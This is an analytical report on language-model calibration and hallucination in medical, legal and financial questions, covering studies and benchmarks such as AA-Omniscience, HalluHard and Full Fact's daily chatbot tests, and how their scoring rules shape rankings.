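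Accuracy also varied between specialties. GPT-4o answered 84.4% of the psychiatry questions correctly, but only 70.9% of those in internal medicine and in surgery.

### Differences between specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put 1,810 questions from 11 specialties to ten open models and three OpenAI models. Six specialties were common ones such as cardiology, and five were fields that medical tests usually neglect, such as occupational therapy. They tried several measures of confidence, including asking a model to rate its own answer. Semantic entropy, based here on how often a model chose the same option across ten answers to a question, worked best overall, so they used it to compare specialties.

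Accuracy varied most between specialties for the weaker models. Mistral-7B scored from 40% in infectious diseases to 79% in biomedical engineering, while DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, scored between 83% and 93%. These ranges exclude speech-language pathology, where every model did badly.

The table gives some results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The number of wrong answers is estimated from the accuracy and the number of questions.

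| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 | about 6 of 106 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 | about 25 of 372 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 | about 14 of 145 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 | about 15 of 145 |
| Neurology | 87.5% | 0.75 | about 18 of 145 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 | about 89 of 130 |

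GPT-4.1 was almost equally accurate in clinical psychology and clinical laboratory science, but its confidence was a far better guide to which answers were wrong in psychology. Cardiology and gastroenterology show a similar contrast. These differences may be real and due to the field rather than the difficulty of the questions, but the test included too few wrong answers to establish this. With about 15 errors, chance alone could easily move the measure of how well confidence identifies wrong answers by 0.1 in either direction.

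The speech-language results are also suspect because all 13 models scored 27–35% on four-option questions, and GPT-4.1 did hardly better than a model with 3 billion parameters. If the questions were merely difficult, larger models should have done better, so a fault in the questions or the answer key is a plausible explanation. The published calibration figures for this specialty can't be right. At 31% accuracy, confidence scores that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones give a Brier score of at least 0.21, but the study reports 0.016 as the average of GPT-4.1's Brier score and ECE.

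Testoni and Calixto also grouped the questions by type. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 85% of definition questions correctly, but only 63% of questions about procedures and operations. Confidence was also less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on the harder question types. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

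Difficulty does not always weaken discrimination, though. Llama-3.2-3B was poorly calibrated and was the least accurate model on most types of question, yet its confidence was the best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on every type. An inaccurate model's confidence can therefore still help users decide which answers to check.

### From examination questions to patients

An examination question supplies the relevant facts and has a correct answer, whereas a doctor may have an incomplete patient history and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, came somewhat closer to clinical practice by giving 21 models 29 cases in stages. At each stage, the model answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis or treatment before it received more information.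 The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.

The models usually got the final diagnosis right. They did worst at differential diagnosis, listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms so far. Many models failed more than 80% of these questions, but a model passed only if it named every correct disease and no incorrect one. By the study's more lenient measure, overall accuracy was 81–90%, and accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis.

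Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that models settle on one answer too early. That would be a form of overconfidence, but the study did not measure confidence, and a model could also fail by listing too many diseases. The researchers tested the models without optional reasoning settings or web search, so the results understate how well the same models could perform for users.

Results look better under a different scoring rule. The medical reference service epocrates describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 published cases. This rule only checks whether the correct diagnosis is somewhere on the list. That may matter most to a doctor looking for ideas, but a doctor who uses the list to rule out diseases needs it to be complete.

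Models also seem to be better at recall than at judgement about a patient. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested both in a single examination on prenatal diagnosis, so the field was the same. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on questions about patients even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the chief physician. A high examination score is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model performs with patients if most of the questions test recall.

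A model's stated confidence may be least useful when information is missing. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) that models gave the same numerical confidence for patients unlike any in their training as for textbook cases. In his group's tests, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question less than 8% of the time and another never did. These rates rose to 97% and about 74% when the group used a framework it had designed to make models look for missing context.

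### Invented cases and confidence in law

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked models specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Developers have long since replaced both models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current ones make such errors.

Newer models still misdescribe cases. GPT-5 sometimes answered incorrectly that the Supreme Court had not overruled a decision, even when given the later decision that overruled it. This was a reading error, whereas Dahl and colleagues mainly tested memory, so the two results don't show a trend.

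*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measured the stated confidence of a much more recent model, GPT-6 Luna, in choosing the holding (the legal point that a court decided) that fits a citation. One condition left out the correct holding, so the right response was to abstain. In a pilot test of 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding 60% of the time when the correct one was missing, and its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91%.

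GPT-6 Luna's confidence figures contained information about which picks were wrong, although even 85% confidence had to be read as a warning. When the researchers treated any answer below 90% confidence as an abstention, the number of wrong picks fell sharply, matching the result of a more elaborate safeguard. Finding the right threshold takes a set of questions with known answers, which a lawyer with one question does not have. The test also encourages guessing, because a list of plausible holdings suggests that one of them is correct.

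*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tracks the most dangerous errors with a high-confidence error rate, the percentage of all cases in which a model reaches the wrong legal conclusion and rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The paper reports a pronounced pattern of such errors. It acknowledges that the rate measures risk, not calibration. A model that always gives 9 out of 10 and is right 90% of the time has a high-confidence error rate of 10%, although its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. A law firm can still use the rate to estimate how many confident mistakes to expect per hundred cases, provided its own cases resemble those in the test.

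### The claim that chatbots get 57% of financial answers wrong

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI models had answered 57% of financial questions wrongly. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, has a commercial interest in showing that consumers can't rely on general chatbots. The figure may still be right, but that interest is a reason to examine the scoring rules.

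Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, and based the headline figure on the 17 models still in use. The questions covered topics such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required.

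This rule fails many answers that are mostly right. If a complete answer needs eight items and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get all eight right only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. This happens to be the average pass rate Saturn found.

The types of failure also suggest that the 57% mainly measures how often an answer lacks something Saturn thinks an adviser should include, rather than how often a chatbot says something false. Answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up 18.4% of failures, and answers that were incomplete in other ways made up 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated ones for 2.3%. If these shares apply to the 57%, about 3.5% of all answers failed because of an invented rule and 1.3% because of an outdated one. The 1.3% may be too low, since an old tax threshold could also count as another kind of error.

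Omissions can still cost people money, for example when someone learns how a pension withdrawal works but not the deadline for making it. A Chinese news report on the study, 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), notes that some models left out tax changes that were about to take effect. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule wrongly, which could have cost the user £17,500.

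Pass rates varied widely with question difficulty and model. The average was 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, passing 61% overall and 33% on the hardest questions, while Haiku 4.5 passed only 18% overall. Saturn observed that wrong answers had the same authoritative tone as right ones, though it did not ask the models how confident they were. If the tone is the same at every level of difficulty, readers will be misled most often on the hardest questions.

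The study also did not compare the chatbots' answers with what people would do without a chatbot. Another team, whose work features in WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, simulated the lifetime effects of following chatbots' advice. People who followed it generally ended up with more savings than those who didn't, although the advice was weaker on complicated matters such as losing a job. An answer that fails Saturn's test can therefore still leave a person better off than no advice would.

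### Does the field matter, or only the difficulty?

The 12 models in Omar's study averaged about 74% confidence and about 60% accuracy, so they were overconfident by about 14 percentage points. Michael and colleagues found a gap of 9 points, but their questions were mostly general and their models answered more of them correctly. The hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence increases with question difficulty, could account for the whole difference, though the two studies also used different models.

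In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison by testing the same models in every field. They gave six open reasoning models from 2025, with 4 to 33 billion parameters, questions from medicine, law, finance, mathematics and two general collections. They then compared the models' stated confidence with more than ten other ways of estimating whether an answer was right, most of them small classifiers applied to the model's written reasoning or its activations.

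Stated confidence had the worst calibration of the main methods, with an average ECE of 0.279. When used to sort answers into right and wrong, it identified only 14% of the wrong ones. The classifiers did better but were still not dependable. The best ECE was 0.148 and the best AUROC was 0.672, and no method achieved both.

Calibration was worst on the medical questions, where answers given with high confidence were hardly more accurate than those given with low confidence under nearly every method. It was best on the general questions, with finance and mathematics in between. The finance questions require calculations from company reports, so their similarity to mathematics suggests that calibration may depend more on the kind of thinking a question requires than on its subject.

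This is the best evidence that the field has an effect, but it has two weaknesses. The comparison did not match questions by how often the models got them right. The classifiers were also trained on 6,000 general questions but only 1,000 each from medicine, law, finance and mathematics, so they may have done worse on medical answers because they had trained on fewer of them. In that case, the result would be weak evidence about the reasoning models.

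Calibration can also vary greatly when field and difficulty stay the same. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained one version of a medical image model to write its answer as text and another to give a probability for each possible answer. The second version's calibration error was up to ten times lower on the same images, with similar accuracy on most tasks. It also received more detailed training and had an extra component, so the form of the answer may not explain the whole difference.

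*Commit or Abstain?* found a similar contrast in law. Two models that return probabilities for listed options had expected calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.08, compared with 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna on the same questions. Models can therefore be well calibrated in both medicine and law.

On this evidence, the difficulty of the questions explains much of the overconfidence in specialised fields, and how a model produces its confidence explains some more. The field itself may also have an effect, but this is unproven. "Medicine" may also be too broad a category to be very useful, because the same model's accuracy differed by over 20 percentage points between definitions and procedures. A doctor would learn more from a test on the kind of question they ask than from an average for the whole field.

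### Three wrong answers and their causes

Testoni and Calixto reproduce DeepSeek-R1-70B's answer to an examination question about a tall 28-year-old man with very flexible joints, a known heart murmur and sudden ripping chest pain. The signs suggest Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and a tear in the aorta. Asked which murmur he was likely to have, the model chose one typical of a faulty aortic valve. Testoni and Calixto don't say whether the answer is correct, but it is probably wrong. Marfan syndrome is more closely associated with a floppy mitral valve, and the murmur this causes was among the options.

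Outdated knowledge is an unlikely cause because the association has been in textbooks for decades. The model's reasoning includes the doubtful claim that an aortic valve with two flaps instead of three is common in Marfan syndrome. This claim could reflect missing knowledge, or it could be a justification for an answer already chosen, since the printed response gives the answer before the reasoning.

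The evidence about confidence is clearer. In its reasoning, the model interrupted itself several times with "Wait" and noted that the murmur it expected was not among the options. Its final explanation contains none of this doubt, so a user who sees only that explanation gets no warning. Testoni and Calixto found that such signs in the reasoning can help predict errors. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, a simple formula based on the length of the reasoning, the number of questions the model asked itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait" had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for average token probability.

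In 2023 a New York lawyer representing an injured passenger against the airline Avianca asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. The cases it supplied included *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which does not exist. When the lawyer asked whether the case was real, ChatGPT answered that it was and that it could be found in the main legal databases. The court fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

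This answer was a confabulation. Outdated training data can't explain it, because no such case had ever existed. Missing knowledge best explains its content, since the model evidently had no suitable case to recall, and the model's assurance when asked directly shows misjudged confidence. The lawyer's request may also have contributed, because it assumed that courts had decided cases in his favour.

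According to Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance*, Claude was asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency in 2026 and falsely stated that the exchange Binance was registered with the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator. In 2021 the regulator had ordered Binance to stop regulated activities in the UK.

This answer is not enough to determine the cause of the error. The order implies that Binance had some regulated status before 2021, so the model may have drawn on old text. If so, its training cutoff did not cause the error, since any model in use in 2026 has been trained on years of text written after the order. But other exchanges are registered with the regulator, and the model could equally have inferred that a large exchange like Binance must be too.

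Asking the same model several times about Binance's status in each of 2020, 2022 and 2026 would help distinguish these possibilities. A correct answer for 2022 would show that the model had the newer fact, and different answers for the same year would suggest that it was guessing.

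## What trustworthiness benchmarks measure and what they miss

Benchmarks collect hundreds or thousands of answers, but they can show why models make mistakes like Claude's about Binance only if they score different kinds of failure separately. Few benchmarks separate errors caused by outdated knowledge from other errors.

### Earlier tests of truthfulness

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. An answer passed if it contained no false statement, so a model could have scored 100% by replying "I have no comment" every time. For this reason, the researchers also reported how many answers were informative. The test measures whether a model repeats falsehoods that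 were common in its training text, which is a different problem from missing a rare fact or recalling an old one. It is now mainly of historical interest, also because its questions have long been public and current models have probably trained on them.

*TrustLLM* (2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Its truthfulness tests looked for wrong answers from memory, wrong answers from supplied documents, sycophancy, and failure to correct a false statement in the user's question. *TrustLLM* named outdated training data as one reason for wrong answers from memory, but it counted outdated and invented answers alike as wrong, so its results could not show how many errors came from outdated data.

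### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, designed its benchmark AA-Omniscience to favour declining to answer over guessing wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis, version 1.1, from October 2026, also covers 42 topics but has 3,000 questions.

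The questions ask for short, exact facts, such as which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, the rule that limits which losses a party in breach has to pay for. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, using official documentation and other recognised sources. The researchers tried each question on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. Because the scores reflect performance on difficult questions, error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

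Models must answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to say when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it sets no confidence threshold.

Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is graded partially correct and "28.0" incorrect.

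If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four grades, in that order, the three main measures are:

- Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The net score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and adds nothing for the rest. It ranges from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It excludes correct answers, so a rate of 69% doesn't mean that 69% of the model's answers are false.

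### Fewer right answers but a higher rank

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%.

Subtracting Fable's net score from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers, 68 − 46 = 22%. It declined the other 10% of questions or got them partly right, so its hallucination rate was 22/(22 + 10), or about 69%.

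Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy was A, it answered 0.11 × (1 − A) of the questions wrongly, and its net score gives

A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54

This makes A about 0.59, with about 5% of answers wrong. The table compares the two models, with rounded figures.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | 37% | 10% |
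| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Incorrect answers as a share of correct and incorrect ones | 7% | 24% |

The last row is probably the most useful for someone reading an answer. About one in four of Fable's definite answers to these hard questions was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

Carbon gave fewer right answers than Fable, but this doesn't prove that it had less knowledge, because accuracy also depends on how often a model guesses. Carbon would have matched Fable's accuracy if it had answered every question it declined or got partly right, and had been correct on about a quarter of them. A model that follows the scoring rule should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, so Carbon may well have withheld that many right answers.

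The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to half of the questions it had got neither right nor wrong (5% of the total). It would give the same number of wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% (22/32) to 81% (22/27).

This also affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points to the index, 10 for accuracy and 5 for one minus the hallucination rate. Fable's contribution would fall from about 8.4 points to 8.2, even though it gave more correct answers and no additional wrong ones.

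### The size of the penalty

The one-point penalty for a wrong answer is a choice, and changing it can change which of the two models ranks higher. The table shows the same answers scored with other penalties.

| Points deducted per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, the models' scores are too close to tell apart given the rounding. With a nine-point penalty, Fable would score far below a model that never answered. A lawyer who checks every citation anyway might reasonably prefer Fable because it finds more citations, while a patient who can't check a dose would be safer with Carbon.

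These figures were recalculated from answers the models had already given. The prompt did not mention a penalty, and a model might decline to answer more often if the prompt included a nine-point penalty for mistakes. However, earlier experiments with stated penalties suggest that models adjust too little.

A model that declines every question scores zero. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, a score of zero would have ranked fourth of 36, because only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, one of the lowest hallucination rates. That was about 22% of all questions, so its net score was about −6. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% correctly but scored about −10.

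The leading models now score around 50, so a model that declined every question would no longer rank near the top on net score. It would still have the lowest possible hallucination rate. When Artificial Analysis ranked models on the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything, so its low rate doesn't show that it would answer questions about drug doses reliably.

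### Progress since 2025 and differences between fields

The best net score at launch was 4.8, from Claude Opus 4.1. The best in November 2026 was 54, on a different set of questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new version, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the rise.

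The original questions allow a fairer comparison. On those, Claude Fable 5 scored 43 in 2026 with an accuracy of 65%, while the most accurate models when the test launched had reached 39%. However, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gain may also look larger than it is because the researchers made the test hard for the models of 2025, which probably lowered those models' scores more than those of later ones.

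Anthropic's and Google's models improved in different ways. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 got 36% of answers right and about 31% wrong, while Fable 5 got 65% right and 22% wrong. However, Fable 5's hallucination rate was higher, at about 63% compared with 48%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the benchmark's launch in 2025 with a net score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%, the lowest of any model. New questions alone could hardly cause such a fall, so Google's models evidently decline to answer much more readily. Declining more often can also mean giving fewer correct answers. Argon's net score was below the top three, which implies an accuracy of less than about 49%.

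When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in 2025, different models led in different fields. Opus 4.1 ranked first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a less capable model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A hospital and a law firm could therefore reasonably have chosen different models.

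Artificial Analysis currently colours each model's score in a field by how it compares with other models' scores in that field, from red for the worst to green for the best. Readers can use the colours to choose a model for legal questions, but not to tell whether models are more reliable in law than in medicine. Raw scores would not settle that either, because one field's questions may be harder.

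### Which causes AA-Omniscience can detect

AA-Omniscience detects both missing knowledge and misjudged confidence but doesn't fully separate them. Low accuracy mostly indicates missing knowledge, and many wrong answers with few refusals indicate poor judgement about when to answer. But the models never state how confident they are, so the benchmark can't measure calibration.

The benchmark barely tests for outdated knowledge. Jackson and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the questions needed information that first became public in 2025, so models with older training data lost little. The researchers also wrote dates and version numbers into questions so that each would have a single right answer, but this excludes questions where a user asks what the rule is and means the current rule. Outdated recall does the most harm in those cases. A superseded answer would lose one point, the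 same as an invented one.

### HalluHard and claims that need a source

AA-Omniscience questions are answered with a name or a number, whereas people usually ask chatbots for explanations and then follow up. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conversation with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model wrote a natural follow-up question, so every conversation had three answers.

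The models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge then picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read them in full, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. In programming, where citations are rare, a whole answer failed if it contained an invented package, import or function.

The table shows the hallucination rates of two models with and without web search.

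| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the figures describe early 2026. Web search roughly halved Opus 4.5's average rate, but it did not clearly improve GPT-5.2's legal answers or Opus's programming.

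A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure, so a rate of 74% does not mean that three quarters of GPT-5.2's medical claims were false. On research questions without search, 28% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference, and 74% had content that the cited source did not support. Search cut these rates to 6% and 52%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The models could therefore find the right paper but not check its details.

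In one failed claim, the model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrongly described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

Single-question tests can't show how hallucination rates change during a conversation. In the three fields that required citations, the rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, probably because follow-up questions narrowed the task.

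HalluHard mainly detects missing knowledge. In a smaller test of 350 short questions, the same researchers asked models about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and answered wrongly more often when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains some information about a real item, enough to encourage a guess but not enough for a correct answer. This fits the evidence that a familiar name can stop a model from declining.

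An outdated answer can pass HalluHard. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat outdated training data as a separate problem from hallucination, and they chose medical guidelines that were public before 2023. If a model recommended lorcaserin and correctly cited the 2018 Korean obesity guideline, the judge would find a real source that supports the claim. One of the four kinds of legal question concerns changes in the law, but the judge still checks claims against the cited source, not the current law.

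### Calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam

Neither benchmark asks models how sure they are, but Humanity's Last Exam does. Its standard prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence figure. The exam's creators then calculate a calibration error from groups b of answers with similar confidence:

√( Σ (n_b/n) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

This resembles expected calibration error (ECE), except that it squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more.

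When the exam came out in early 2025, the models its creators tested answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 70%. Newer models have since replaced them, and the errors were high partly because the exam was hard. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question. Its calibration error is 85% if it gets 5% right and 45% if it gets 45% right. The error almost halves, but the model's confidence still doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers, because it is the same for every question. Calibration error on this exam can therefore fall only because models know more.

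Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) can show that a model misjudged its confidence, but not why its answer was wrong. Many of the questions need long reasoning, so a confident mistake may not come from a missing fact. A newer version, HLE-Diamond, could help separate these causes because it has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis asks models for their confidence on HLE-Diamond but reports only accuracy, overall and on each half. A separate calibration error for the knowledge half would be more relevant to specialist facts.

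### Automated graders

Language models grade the answers in most of these benchmarks, because people could not mark so many each time a new model comes out. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them about ten hours each. They agreed on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, and the automated judge agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%.

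That is close to human performance, but the remaining 12% is more than the 8-point difference between the two models' averages with web search. The comparison still holds if the judge makes the same mistakes with both models. It could fail if one model's citations are harder to check, which is a real possibility because Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT cited more research papers.

The original instructions for AA-Omniscience's grader were inconsistent, even though short answers should be easier to grade. The instructions counted "100.2 million" as correct when the right answer was 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the right answer was 28 million. They also marked "1.5" as incorrect when the answer was version 1.5.0 of a software library, although many programmers would treat the two as the same. Such cases affect the net score because an incorrect answer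 loses a point and a partially correct one doesn't.

Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and got almost the same scores each time. This shows that chance has little effect on the total, but a grader can make the same mistake in every run. They chose the original grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human grading better than the others they tried. The current grader is GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly, although the models had not changed.

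### Answer keys that are wrong or out of date

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on that test, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

Penalising wrong answers increases the effect of errors in the answer key. A model that answers correctly where the key is wrong loses the point it should have earned and a second point as a penalty. If 3% of the key were wrong, a model that knew every answer would score 94 instead of 100. A model that declined those questions would get the same score whether or not the key was right, so key errors slightly favour cautious models. For comparison, three models in the November ranking were within 8 points of each other.

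Answer keys also go out of date, as some in the Chinese law test LawBench did. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include a question whose answer is a setting in "CPython 3.8 or later" (CPython is the standard version of the Python programming language). A future release could rename the setting and make the key wrong.

Benchmark designers can keep their answer keys from going out of date by choosing facts that never change, as SimpleQA does, but this excludes the questions on which models give outdated answers. TempoMed-Bench avoids this problem by naming the guideline's year. Testing a model's answers about current rules requires someone to keep the key up to date.

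### Full Fact's daily questions

In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes it as a public benchmark that outsiders can audit. According to the charity's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. People, not language models, marked the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

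Full Fact marks answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Timeliness covers whether an answer is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its information may be out of date. Of the four current benchmarks described here, only this one tests directly for outdated knowledge. Transparency includes expressing uncertainty, so the benchmark also covers misjudged confidence, although it doesn't compare numerical confidence with accuracy. False claims caused by missing knowledge are marked under factuality, along with false claims that have any other cause.

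The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive subjects. However, they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, so an answer that was current and accurate for England could still mislead someone in Scotland.

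The small number of questions is the main weakness. If staff asked every question daily for ten weeks, they collected about 1,500 answers from each chatbot, but these covered only 22 subjects. Repeating the questions gives a good estimate of how reliably a chatbot answers them, but little evidence of how it would answer others. The questions also concern civic life, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well chatbots answer questions about medical guidelines or tax law.

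Repeating a test daily can provide evidence about the cause of an error that a single test can't. A model's weights don't normally change overnight, so if a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, missing or outdated knowledge in those weights can't be the whole explanation. Different search results, or chance in how the model words its answer, are more likely reasons.

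Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, reported in December 2026, measures this kind of reliability on easy questions. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time. This is a strict standard, since a model that gets a question right 99% of the time has only about a 90% chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row. The best model, which was not one of Google's, scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

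## What happens to the errors when each cause is removed

If models give wrong answers because they lack current knowledge, supplying the right document should prevent many of those errors. Developers should also be able to correct misjudged confidence without teaching the model new facts, if it is a separate fault. Researchers have tried both remedies, which also tests these explanations. However, fewer errors with a document don't prove that the model lacked the knowledge, because a document also helps a model that had stored a fact but failed to recall it.

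### The same questions with and without search

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four models that can search the web. The paper's revised version reports tests from August 2026. One set of 783 questions asked about facts from before May 2024 that the models could have learned in training, such as who ran a company in a given year. Another 288 questions asked about present facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. The models could answer without searching or search up to twice per question.

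| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Reduction in errors | Recent changes, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 62% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 51% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 57% | 60.8% |

Search removed between half and two thirds of the errors on older facts, so at least that share probably came from facts the models lacked or could not recall. The remaining errors could have the same cause, because the search itself may have failed.

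The figures for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 are less reliable than the others because they conflict with Kale's counts of how individual answers changed. Those counts imply that, without search, GPT-5 got at most 47% right and Sonnet 4.6 at most 52%. The counts for Haiku 4.5 match its accuracy figure. Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the older questions, and search corrected 295 wrong answers, made 33 right answers wrong and left 143 wrong answers uncorrected.

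Results in specialised fields vary more. Biomedical search tools barely changed accuracy on current guidelines in TempoMed-Bench, while web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in HalluHard.

### Deciding whether to search

The models searched on 88–94% of the questions about recent changes. The questions were designed so that every answer given without searching would be wrong. These answers make up about 18% of Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers on this set and 40% of GPT-5-mini's.

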